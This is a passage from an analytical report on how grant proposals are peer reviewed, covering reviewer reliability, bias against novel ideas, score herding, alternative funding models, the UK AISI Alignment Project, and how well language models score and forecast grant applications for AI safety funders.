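By contrast, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found generally very high agreement among reviewers of a European Union research scheme, and thought the high quality of the proposals might be part of the reason. High agreement is compatible with low reliability. If nearly every proposal gets a score between 85 and 95, any two reviewers' scores will be close, but they may still be a poor guide to which proposal is better. One of the Norwegian funders had the smallest disagreements of the four and also the lowest intraclass correlation, because its scores were bunched together.

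### How many reviewers would be enough?

Averaging more reviewers makes a score more reliable, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives the size of the gain. Let r be the reliability of one reviewer, and split the variation in a single reviewer's scores into a part r that comes from the applications and a part 1 − r that comes from everything else. Averaging k independent reviewers leaves the first part as it was and divides the second by k. The share that comes from the applications is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), and multiplying top and bottom by k gives the usual form:

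reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.2, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. If another three people scored the same applications, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.43. Reaching 0.8 takes sixteen reviewers (3.2 / 4), which is more than five times the work for less than twice the reliability. The table applies the formula to the figures above.

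| Applications | One reviewer | Average of three | Reviewers needed for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong NIH applications (Forscher and colleagues) | about 0.08 | 0.20 | about 48 |
| Worked example | 0.20 | 0.43 | 16 |
| Four Norwegian funders (Hesselberg and colleagues) | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 19 to 10 |
| Austrian Science Fund (Mutz and colleagues) | 0.26 | 0.51 | 12 |
| All NIH applications (Erosheva and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |

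Sixteen reviewers per application would be too many for a field as small as AI safety. For the 581 applications in the Manifund round, it would have meant 9,296 reviews. If each person reviewed six applications, as in the Wisconsin panels, that would take about 1,550 reviewers, more than the 1,400 full-time workers in the narrower estimate of the field's size. Many of those workers would be applicants themselves, or friends of applicants. At the Wisconsin fee of $500 per person, the reviewing would have cost about $775,000 to give away $1 million. With three reviewers per application, the round would have needed about 290 people and $145,000.

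Sixteen reviews per application are more practical for large grants. If a careful review takes four hours, sixteen take 64. That is far too much for a $50,000 grant, which at the field's present pace gets less than two and a half hours of a grantmaker's time, but it is reasonable for a $5 million grant. Even if the funder had to review five such applications for each one it accepted, it would grant about $15,600 per reviewer hour, not far below the $20,000 that grantmakers move now. A funder could also assign two or three reviewers to every application and add more for those near the cut-off, where one extra opinion is most likely to change the decision.

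Adding reviewers doesn't remove errors they share, because the formula holds only if their errors are independent. Cortes and Lawrence make a related point in defence of inconsistency, that if a committee will make mistakes anyway, some variation in them may keep one type of paper from being rejected every time. Averaging also hides how much reviewers disagree. A proposal that four reviewers think outstanding and twelve think hopeless gets a poor mean score, although it may be the sort of high-variance work that a hits-based funder wants to reconsider.

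### Do better scores go with better results?

Since reviewers can agree and still be wrong, the more important question is whether projects with better scores turn out better.

NIH reviewers' scores seem at first to predict how productive a grant will be. Li and Agha (2015), in *Does peer review choose the best science?*, followed more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents. Reviewers might simply have given good scores to famous people at rich universities, who would have done well anyway. To separate what reviewers learn from the application from the effect of the applicant's reputation, Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, grant histories, institutions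 and career stages. Worse scores were still associated with weaker results.

The gap was much wider for high-impact publications (19 per cent) than for publications in general (7 per cent). That counts in favour of peer review for funders who care mainly about finding the few best results.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the top 20 per cent of applications. Within that group, scores did little to distinguish more productive grants from less productive ones. Fang and colleagues considered this the relevant comparison today because NIH programmes often fund only about one application in ten, so reviewers have to choose among strong proposals.

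The two results are consistent because review separates weak applications from strong ones better than it ranks the strong ones. This also explains why the Wisconsin reviewers seemed to agree on nothing while reviewers of the full set of NIH applications agreed fairly well. Suppose that scores and later results both follow bell curves and correlate at 0.4 across all applications. Among the fifth of applications with the best scores, the correlation would be only about 0.2, so scores would account for 4 per cent of the variation in results instead of 16. The correlation falls because these applications are more alike, even though the reviewers are just as skilled.

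With 130,000 grants, even a weak average tendency for better-scored grants to do better is easy to detect, and a funder as large as the NIH benefits from it across its whole budget. But a funder choosing between two good proposals learns very little from a slight difference in their scores.

Cortes and Lawrence checked reviewers' scores in a different field, using papers submitted to the 2014 NeurIPS conference. Seven years after the conference, they counted citations for the 414 accepted papers and found no correlation with the scores (0.05, with a margin of error about as large). They also traced 680 rejected papers that were published elsewhere, and among these, papers with better scores had collected more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but bad at identifying strong ones.

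An AI safety funder could reasonably use two or three reviewers to remove weak proposals, but should be much less willing to use small differences in their scores to choose among the rest. The Wisconsin team and others have suggested choosing among those by lottery. Citations are an awkward measure for this field, though, because the most valuable result might be a test that a company uses on its next model or a clause in a law, and neither may appear in a journal. The NIH evidence also covers only projects that the NIH funded. If its reviewers tended to reject unusual ideas that would have succeeded, the citation data would not show it.

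## Do reviewers mark down new ideas? An experiment at a medical school

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tests whether reviewers mark down unusual ideas by measuring how novel each proposal was and checking how novelty affected its scores. This test does not require knowing which projects would succeed.

The experiment was part of a real competition at a leading American medical school, which put out an open call for ideas about diseases of the hormone system. The twelve best proposals won $2,500 each and became the starting point for a later round with $1 million in seed grants. The organisers received 150 proposals, each about six pages long, and recruited 142 faculty members to score them. About a third of these reviewers had published on these diseases, a third had not but had co-written papers with someone who had, and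 a third had no connection to the subject.

Each reviewer scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact, without knowing who had written them or what the other reviewers thought. That produced 2,130 scores, about 14 per proposal. Random assignment matters because staff who choose reviewers by hand may send unusual proposals to particular people, making it impossible to tell whether a low score came from the proposal or the choice of reviewer.

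To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with terms from the vocabulary that the US National Library of Medicine uses to index research papers. A typical proposal had twelve terms, which make 66 pairs. The team looked up every pair in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and calculated what share had never appeared together in an earlier paper. They then ranked the proposals from least to most novel.

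The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, with a margin of error of about 1.25 points. That gap is about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). The estimate allows for differences in topic, length and the author's publication record, and uses only 689 of the scores because the team had this information only for proposals from inside the university. It also assumes that scores change with novelty in a straight line, but they rose slightly with novelty among the more conventional proposals, and most of the drop came from the most novel fifth. Reviewers seem to have preferred slightly new ideas to both conventional and very new ones.

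Very novel proposals may actually be worse on average. Boudreau and colleagues could not rule this out, since nobody tracked how the projects turned out. A pair of terms can be new because nobody had thought of combining them, or because the combination makes no sense.

For a funder looking for hits, it matters more that the reviewers didn't seem to notice that novel proposals might be long shots. Their scores for the most novel proposals were no more spread out than their scores for the rest. If they had noticed, some might have given very high scores and others very low ones.

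In *Choose Your Moments* (2023), Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader argue that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings, so agencies that rank proposals by average score tend to reject them. If so, a funder could look for proposals that divide reviewers. The medical school's results suggest this would often miss novel proposals, because most reviewers marked them down by similar amounts. Adding reviewers wouldn't help either, because averaging doesn't remove an error they all share. Boudreau and colleagues suggest warning reviewers about their own limits and giving them a separate measure of each proposal's novelty.

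### Specialists gave lower scores

The same experiment tested how reviewers treat work close to their own. To measure closeness, the team compared the index terms on each reviewer's past papers with those on each proposal. Reviewers whose work was furthest from a proposal scored it about one point higher than those whose work was closest. Reviewers who had never published on hormone diseases gave scores 0.37 points higher on average than those who had.

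The data don't fit well with the idea that specialists gave lower scores to keep money from competitors. A jealous reviewer should be hardest on proposals that are both very new and close to the reviewer's own work, but the team found no such extra penalty. Scores also rose smoothly the further a proposal was from the reviewer's own work, without a sudden drop for the closest proposals. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more, and that most of what they notice is flaws. For example, a non-specialist can see that a cure would be valuable but can't tell that the proposed dose is wrong.

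An earlier study of NIH committees by the economist Danielle Li found the reverse, that applicants who cited committee members were more likely to win grants. Those committees knew who the applicants were and discussed them openly, whereas the medical school hid all names. Specialists may therefore judge the work harshly but favour people they know. Both effects could occur together in a field as small as AI safety, where reviewers can often guess who wrote a proposal.

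Reviewers' harshness toward proposals close to their own work creates a problem for any funder that sends each proposal to the nearest expert. Suppose a proposal on reading a model's internal state goes to people who do that work every day, while a proposal on verifying treaties goes to generalists because the field has few treaty experts. The treaty proposal could score up to a point higher without being better. A funder can correct for this by giving each reviewer a mix of close and distant proposals and comparing each score with that reviewer's usual score.

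### Other people's scores

The medical school's reviewers worked alone, but reviewers on most panels share their scores. Jacqueline Lane and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of sharing in *Conservatism Gets Funded*, which reports experiments in two real medical research competitions. The first had 47 proposals and awards of up to $1,000, and the second had 50 proposals and five awards of up to $50,000. In total, 369 reviewers took part. After scoring a proposal, reviewers saw a range of scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to "other reviewers", and could then change their own score.

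Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores reduced theirs by 0.76 points on average, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Almost every change was toward the invented scores. The 37 reviewers in a control group saw only their own score again, and none of them changed it.

The comparison between 0.76 and 0.45 is not quite fair, because reviewers who started with a very high score could only see lower ones, and those who started very low could only see higher ones. When Lane and colleagues kept only reviewers who had started in the middle of the scale, the figures were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, a difference within the margin of error. When they compared each of these reviewers with themselves across several proposals, the gap widened to 0.91 down against 0.51 up. Overall, there is strong evidence that people follow the group and moderate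 evidence that they follow it further down than up.

Reviewers who saw lower scores were also more likely to give reasons about the proposal itself, such as its design or impact (85 per cent, compared with 74 per cent of those who saw higher scores). Many of the others wrote only that they were confident in their judgement or agreed with their colleagues. Reviewers seem more likely to reread a proposal for missed flaws after seeing someone else's low score than for missed strengths after seeing a high one.

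To estimate the effect on a real panel, Lane and colleagues selected 160 reviews in which the invented scores happened to match what the other reviewers had actually given. In this group, 40 scores fell, 14 rose and 106 stayed the same. The changes would have replaced four of the ten winners in the first competition and two of the five in the second.

Sharing scores also made reviewers agree more. The typical spread of scores for a proposal shrank by 12 per cent in the first competition and 17 per cent in the second, although reviewers received no new facts or arguments. This groupthink helps explain why members of an NIH-style panel agree after a meeting while separate panels do not. A real discussion is different because a colleague who gives a low score can explain it and may have found a fatal error. Lane and colleagues also never measured how risky the projects were, so they inferred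 the conservatism in their title from reviewers' greater attention to weaknesses.

The easiest precaution for AI safety funders is to record every evaluator's score before anyone sees another's. The same applies between funders. If Coefficient shared its reasons for not funding a group, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders could write down their own valuations before reading them.

### Judging the plan or judging the result

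Reviewers could also assess research after someone has done it. In a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the statistician Kevin Gross and the biologist Carl Bergstrom used a model to explain why this might favour bolder choices. In their model, a study is valuable if its result changes what other scientists believe. Reviewers assessing a proposal have to guess the result using their own beliefs. When they assess finished work, they know the result, and the researcher has already chosen the project using the researcher's own beliefs.

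As a simplified example, suppose that reviewers, like the rest of their field, give one hypothesis a 50 per cent chance of being true and another, a long shot, 10 per cent. A researcher with unpublished hints gives the long shot 60 per cent. The field's belief in the long shot will rise by 90 points if it proves true and fall by 10 if it proves false. Reviewers therefore expect an average shift of 18 points (0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 10), but the researcher expects 58 (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 10). The first hypothesis will move belief by 50 points whether it proves true or false, which is more than reviewers expect from the long shot but less than the researcher does.

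| Hypothesis | Chance according to reviewers | Chance according to the researcher | Shift reviewers expect | Shift the researcher expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss-up | 50% | 50% | 50 points | 50 points |
| Long shot | 10% | 60% | 18 points | 58 points |

Reviewers who judge the plans will fund the toss-up, while a researcher who will face review only at the end will choose the long shot. Most scientists need to pass both kinds of review, first for a grant and then for publication, so they have conflicting incentives.

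Reviewing finished work also tests whether the researcher really knew something. If the reviewers were right about the 10 per cent, the researcher will usually finish with a dull result and little credit. But somebody has to pay for the work before the result exists, and a newcomer without savings can't.

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes a real case of such a disagreement, over Mario Capecchi's work on gene targeting. In 1980 Capecchi asked the NIH to fund three projects. Reviewers liked two but thought the third, an attempt to alter chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. The NIH awarded the grant but recommended dropping the third project. Capecchi nevertheless put nearly all the effort into it. When the grant came up for renewal in 1984, the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." Capecchi shared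 a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Stories like this leave out the scientists who ignored good advice and lost their funding, so a fair test has to include failures.

### Long, forgiving grants to people

Azoulay and colleagues looked for such a test among the investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American research organisation. The institute chooses people instead of projects and typically appoints them for five years. At the first renewal, its reviewers mostly want to see that a scientist has started uncertain new work. A strong record clearly improves the odds of staying only at the second renewal. Scientists present their five best papers and a short plan. Those who lose their appointment get two more years of funding while they look for other money. NIH grants usually last three to five years, pay for a specified project, and are harder to renew after a failure.

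The study compared 73 investigators appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 biologists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and depended largely on NIH grants. The researchers dropped people who had no close match in the other group, then gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the investigators.

| Papers published after appointment | Howard Hughes investigators compared with similar scientists |
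|---|---|
| All papers | 39% more |
| Papers among the 5% most cited | 55% more |
| Papers among the 1% most cited | 97% more |
| Papers cited less than the scientist's own earlier worst | 35% more |

The investigators had more hits and more flops. Azoulay and colleagues take the flops as a sign of riskier bets, but flops rose by 35 per cent while total output rose by 39 per cent, so flops were roughly the same share of the papers as before. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different methods, but the change is much clearer among the hits than among the flops. The papers' topics are better evidence of exploration. The investigators' papers used newer index terms than the other scientists' papers and overlapped about 10 per cent less with the same scientist's earlier work.

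The investigators' applications to the NIH also fared slightly worse than those of the comparison group, although their published work was more successful. This fits the idea that NIH panels mark down exploratory work. The investigators may also have put less effort into applications they didn't need.

The institute did not choose investigators at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do something new. Investigators also had more money, and per dollar they published no more papers than the comparison group, so the study can't separate the effect of patient funding from that of larger budgets. Still, with long funding, freedom to change direction and a forgiving first review, investigators published about twice as many papers of the rarest kind. *Funding mechanisms as incentive systems* draws on such comparisons to argue that philanthropists should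 give scientists long, flexible awards.

### One person overrules the reviewers

The US energy agency ARPA-E uses outside reviewers but lets a single programme director override them. Directors are technical experts who serve for about three years. Each designs a programme around a goal, such as cheaper batteries for electric cars, and recommends which proposals to fund. The head of the agency nearly always agrees. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) credits this autonomy with encouraging risk-taking. Directors also have little reason to build a record of safe choices, because they can't make a career at the agency.

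Reviewers score every proposal, but the agency doesn't have to follow the scores, so researchers can compare the directors' choices with the reviewers'. Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, did this for 1,216 proposals submitted between 2009 and 2015, most of which had two to four reviews. For each programme, they set a cutoff at the score that would have funded the same number of proposals. Of the 165 funded projects that had finished by the end of 2015, 55 per cent had scored below the cutoff. If directors had ignored the scores, about 69 per cent would have come from below it, so the directors gave the scores some weight but often departed from them.

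Directors leaned towards proposals that at least one reviewer rated highly. Each extra point on a proposal's highest score, on a five-point scale, raised its chance of funding by about 16 percentage points, while its lowest score made no measurable difference. Between two proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose the one that reviewers disagreed about. They also favoured proposals that reviewers called "creative". If one reviewer out of three used the word, the chance of funding rose by about 13 percentage points, even with the same average score. The word "novel" made no difference. The researchers tested fifteen such words, so the result for "creative" could be luck.

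According to interviews with staff, directors also tried to fund several technical approaches within a programme. For example, the battery programme backed new materials, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. A typical reviewer saw only six proposals, so could not have judged whether one of them added variety. One person who looks at the whole portfolio can judge this, although the choice depends on that person's taste. Some directors said they mixed safe and risky projects, and others said they preferred risky ones.

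The projects that directors rescued did about as well as the others in the short term. They were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a paper, about 3 points more likely to apply for a patent, and about 3 points more likely to attract commercial interest such as private investment. All three differences were smaller than their margins of error. In fifteen such comparisons, Goldstein and Kearney found only two in which rescued projects did worse, and both involved projects that at least one reviewer had scored very low. In one of the two, rescued projects were 14 points less likely to apply for a patent.

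These results support giving directors discretion, but less strongly than they first appear to. With 165 projects, a difference of ten percentage points could easily go undetected. The study also has no results for the proposals that directors turned down despite high scores, and the important results of energy research may take decades to appear. One of the two researchers invests through a firm that backs some ARPA-E companies. The ARPA-E data show that overruling reviewers did little harm, but they don't show that the directors had better judgement. If reviewers' scores barely predict which of several strong proposals will succeed, as the NIH evidence suggests, a director could ignore the scores and choose by whim without doing any worse.

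A funder can give reviewers a similar power through a golden ticket, which lets one reviewer secure funding for a proposal that the rest would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), a study of public review records, favours spending the money on proposals that just missed the cut. Either rule would broaden what a panel funds. But a golden ticket helps a strange proposal only if a reviewer is enthusiastic about it, and at the medical school enthusiastic reviewers were no more common for very novel ideas than for others.

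### From medicine and energy to AI safety

Much of this evidence comes from projects larger and slower than those in AI safety. The average ARPA-E project in the study received $2.4 million and ran for 2.7 years, while the Long-Term Future Fund's average grant was about $37,000. The gap between the Howard Hughes investigators and other scientists appeared only four or five years after the investigators were appointed. Few people in AI safety would plan a five-year project confident that its question would still matter at the end.

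Short, cheap projects make some of these lessons easier to apply. A funder can judge a three-month project by its results far sooner than a five-year one. It could pay for many small first attempts with little review, then base larger grants on their results. This would put more weight on results and less on predictions, as Gross and Bergstrom's model suggests for bold work, without asking newcomers to finance themselves. An evaluator who doubted an idea would see evidence before deciding whether to fund the expensive stage.

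The Howard Hughes model fits established researchers better than newcomers. The institute chose scientists who had already published a major paper without their former supervisors, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the model's effects may not extend to less exceptional people. An AI safety funder could offer similar terms, such as several years of salary that don't depend on a fixed plan, to the minority of its grantees who have a track record. The Long-Term Future Fund followed similar reasoning when it funded Alexander Turner even though the responsible manager doubted his research direction. A funder offering these terms would have to keep its promise not to withdraw the money after one disappointing year, which may be difficult if its donor's wealth depends on the price of AI shares.

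Nobody has run the medical school's test on AI safety proposals, and its measure of novelty would be hard to copy. Medicine has a stable vocabulary and decades of indexed papers, whereas AI safety researchers invent terms every year and publish much of their work on blogs. The bias could be weaker in AI safety, because a young field has fewer settled methods for a new idea to conflict with, or stronger, because reviewers who share friends, employers and funders may agree on which ideas are strange. Open Philanthropy's 2025 technical call writes the same kind of penalty into its rules by setting a higher bar for "moonshots". The funder could find out whether that penalty is justified only by funding some of the moonshots that miss the bar.

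The measures of success in these studies, such as citations, patents and commercial interest, don't carry over well to AI safety either. A funder would have to choose its own measures before making grants, because anyone who picks them afterwards can make almost any portfolio look successful.

Tolerance for failure is also safer in technical research than in political campaigning, because a failed experiment mostly wastes money while a failed campaign can provoke a backlash. The evidence for forgiving grants and bold individual choices therefore applies best to technical research.

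## The Alignment Project: panel review for AI safety, and AI as a reviewer

The clearest example of formal panel review in AI safety is the Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. It opened on 30 July 2025 with £15 million for technical research, mostly on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) and partly on control (stopping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to). Early backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined later, and the total reached £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI.

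UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage competition for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants had six weeks to send a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Assessors judged whether each idea was relevant, feasible, innovative and likely to be useful in practice, and whether the team could carry it out. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor, an expert AISI assigned to them. A panel that excluded these sponsors assessed the final versions. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

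UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, and 60 won grants. About one applicant in eight passed the first stage and six in ten passed the second, so most of the selection was based on summaries of up to 1,200 words. Assessors had one week for that first stage, and nearly a million words to read if applicants used their full allowance. Picking the best eighth also requires the fine distinctions on which NIH and NeurIPS reviewers tended to disagree.

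### What the panel gained and what it cost

The open competition found people whom a grantmaker would probably not have met. One award went to Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists who study how rules and information shape behaviour and will apply that work to AI systems. Another went to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for a method to make AI model training more predictable. AISI chose these examples to show its range, but the number of institutions that applied is good evidence of the competition's reach.

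The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Only organisations could apply, and AISI normally paid monthly in arrears, so many of the individuals whom the Long-Term Future Fund used to support could not have taken part.

The competition also left a record that AISI can defend in public, with published criteria, a list of winners and a rule that kept sponsors off the final panel. A government spending public money needs such a record, but it doesn't show that the panel chose well. With little extra work, AISI could have learned something about the quality of the choices by sending 80 of the short forms to a second group of assessors, as the NeurIPS conference did with a tenth of its papers.

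Slow decisions were the most visible drawback. AISI planned to decide eight to ten weeks after the September deadline, but it announced the winners on 20 February 2026, 23 weeks after the deadline and almost seven months after the launch. Some winners may have heard earlier. Panels can be faster. UK AISI's *Grants* page gives a timetable of at most ten weeks from first form to decision for the institute's Challenge Fund, which awards up to £200,000 per project.

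The competition also used a lot of expert time. If each sponsor gave each applicant one day a week, the four weeks of coaching took about 400 days, of which about 160 went to applicants who won nothing. Those applicants may still have gained better plans to take to other funders.

AISI had promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to run other academic grants. Several members of the team that ran the project had by then left to found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to do alignment research and hopes to raise $100 million to $150 million at first. Neither organisation links the departures to the lack of a second round, and Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist and one of Resolution's founders, gives family reasons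 for leaving. Still, the people best able to judge alignment proposals are usually also the best able to do the research, so a review system that depends on a few of them can lose them quickly. Resolution lists a shortage of experienced researchers among the obstacles to spending money in the field.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, which all paid into the fund, also had an interest in the results, because the research may expose weaknesses in their own products. The rules let each of them score applications. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving argues that safety work inside AI companies covers a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of "a dose of groupthink". Company scores could push an independent fund towards the same range. The guidance does not specify how much weight a funder's own score carried.

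The AI Safety Fund, a smaller scheme, moved closer to its corporate backers over time. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI supported it from late 2023 alongside philanthropists such as Jaan Tallinn, and a separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, managed it. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, an association that those four companies founded, took over the fund, which pays outsiders to test the members' models. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that one group of 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, received more than $5 million. It calls the review "rigorous" but gives no criteria, so AISI's published rules are a clear improvement.

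### How well AI models score applications

AI models could relieve the shortage of reviewers. The Spanish foundation la Caixa already uses them to sort proposals. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) describes how two experts quickly check the proposals with the lowest AI scores, and the foundation rejects a proposal without full review only if both also find it weak. This has slightly reduced the number of full reviews.

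*Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 2,267 applications that two British research councils received in 2023. The best, Google's mid-sized Gemma 3 27B, scored each application ten times with slightly different instructions. The ranking based on its averaged scores correlated at 0.19 with a single human reviewer's ranking, compared with 0.24 between two human reviewers.

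These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the model judges quality. Suppose that a reviewer's score reflects the application's quality plus an error that neither the other reviewers nor the model share. The correlation between two reviewers (0.24) is then the square of one reviewer's correlation with quality, so each reviewer's correlation with quality is about 0.49. The model's correlation with one reviewer (0.19) is its own correlation with quality multiplied by 0.49, so its correlation with quality is about 0.39, roughly four-fifths of a reviewer's. "Quality" here means whatever reviewers agree on, including any prejudice they share against very new ideas.

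The model's scores agreed less with those of the final panel members, with a correlation of 0.14, while two panel members' scores correlated at 0.38. But panel members had already seen the reviewers' scores, which probably made them agree more. Thelwall and colleagues also calculated that, given two applications, the model would pick the one that experts preferred 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

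Current AI would probably do better. The researchers used models small enough to run offline because the applications were confidential, and these models saw only two sections of each application. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable, but greater ability would not stop models from responding to the wrong things. On 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships, the same Gemma model matched experts better when it read only titles and summaries (0.33) than when it read the full text (0.24). This suggests that it reacted more to the topic and presentation than to the details of the plan, which could hurt good plans on unfashionable topics.

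A harder test is whether models can predict research results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) gave models pairs of AI research ideas and asked which would work better on standard benchmarks. Leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3, did no better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reported that small models trained on past results could match or beat frontier models at a similar task. The training data came from public leaderboards, which record a clear winner for thousands of comparisons. AI safety grants produce few such records, and a leaderboard could not score a policy paper.

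### Writing for the machine

*Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on six real British proposals with planted faults, such as inflated budgets, missing key staff and unexplained abbreviations. The reviewers, which all used a small open model from OpenAI, caught 21 per cent of the faults. They noticed 41 per cent of the mismatches between a proposal and the funder's call, but only 6 per cent of the faults that made the writing unclear. Reading one section at a time worked best. Having the model play a council of five experts cost much more and worked no better than a single reading.

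Applicants could exploit these weaknesses. The AI reviewers' comments focused on compliance, such as data protection, so a proposal that repeats the wording of the call and meets every formal requirement should score well even if its central method is vague. Applicants can also score a draft with a public model and rewrite it until the score rises, which they can't do with a human panel. Some of that rise would be luck, because the model's scores for the same proposal varied a good deal between runs.

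AI help with the writing may already improve a proposal's chances with human reviewers. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) examined confidential submissions from two large American universities. Proposals with heavy signs of AI use were about 4 percentage points more likely to get NIH funding than those with light signs, even when the same scientist had written both. There was no significant difference at the National Science Foundation.

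### If several funders ask the same model

Funders who relied on one AI model would share its mistakes, as funders who rely on one expert do. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls this problem algorithmic monoculture.

Using models from different companies helps only a little. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

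Kim and colleagues then simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen AI model, about 20 per cent got no interview. Some of these applicants were presumably a poor fit for the job, and firms ought to agree about them. The simulation shows how much less often rejected applicants get a second chance, but not how many rejections were mistakes.

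A simple formula gives the cost of shared errors. If N evaluators are equally accurate and the errors of any two of them correlate at ρ, their average is as good as that of this many independent evaluators:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0, ten evaluators count as ten. As N grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 no number of evaluators counts as more than two. The table shows the formula applied to two forecasting studies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared three models on 568 questions with known answers, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) compared models from four families.

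| Forecasters | Correlation of errors | Ten are worth | Any number are worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical range (Spiro) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 5.3 to 2.7 | 10 to 3.3 |
| Models from different families (*Preference Optimization*) | 0.40 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Copies of one model (*Preference Optimization*) | 0.68 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini (Spiro) | 0.77 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The two studies measured errors differently, so different models in one can look more alike than copies of a single model in the other. Spiro's figure is also partly unavoidable, because every forecaster will miss a real surprise. Even so, ten AI opinions are clearly worth far fewer than ten independent ones.

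Errors shared by AI models would add to the field's dependence on one large funder only if people adopt them, and it is less clear that they do. Spiro found no sign that users of the forecasting site Metaculus shifted towards AI opinions after ChatGPT appeared, beyond a general movement towards the truth. But the test had only about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and these forecasters are unusually skilled. A grantmaker with two hours for each application is more likely to accept the model's suggestion. Writing down a judgement before reading the model's would help, as it does with colleagues' scores.

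### Forecasts for eighteen AI safety grants

FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, has applied the tool to AI safety proposals. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* covers 18 projects that were seeking money at the end of July 2026. For each project, the tool estimated the chance of success if a donor gave nothing, part of the requested sum or all of it. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

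FutureSearch needed one question that would suit lobbying, research and journalism, so it asked whether, by the end of 2028, a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action that relied on the project's new work. It turned this into a specific event for each project. *Using forecasts to inform donation decisions*, by a FutureSearch employee, explains why the tool compares levels of funding. In an ordinary forecast, the donation counts as a sign that the project is good, because donors pick promising projects. A donor needs to know what the money itself would change, allowing for others who might step in.

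| Project | Event by the end of 2028 | Sum sought | Chance if the donor gives nothing | Chance if the donor gives it all | Gain per $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 250 parliamentarians outside the US listed as supporters | $1M | 39% | 70% | 3.1 points |
| AI Safety Camp | Two outputs adopted by recognised safety groups | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 20 points |
| Abram Demski's research | Two safety groups adopt it | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 7.6 points |
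| GPAI Policy Lab | One outside body uses or cites its work | $2.47M | 11% | 27% | 0.6 points |
| Transluce | Two AI companies or state institutes document using its tools | $1.96M | 21% | 31% | 0.5 points |
| Tarbell Center | Two official proceedings cite journalism it supported | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 1.8 points |

ControlAI gains the most from full funding, but AI Safety Camp gains far more per dollar. Neither ranking measures merit, because the events differ in difficulty and importance. The question also suits reliable projects better than high-variance ones. For example, Demski's mathematical research counts as a success if two groups adopt it, whether it is mildly useful or solves a central problem. A funder looking for major successes would have to estimate their size separately.

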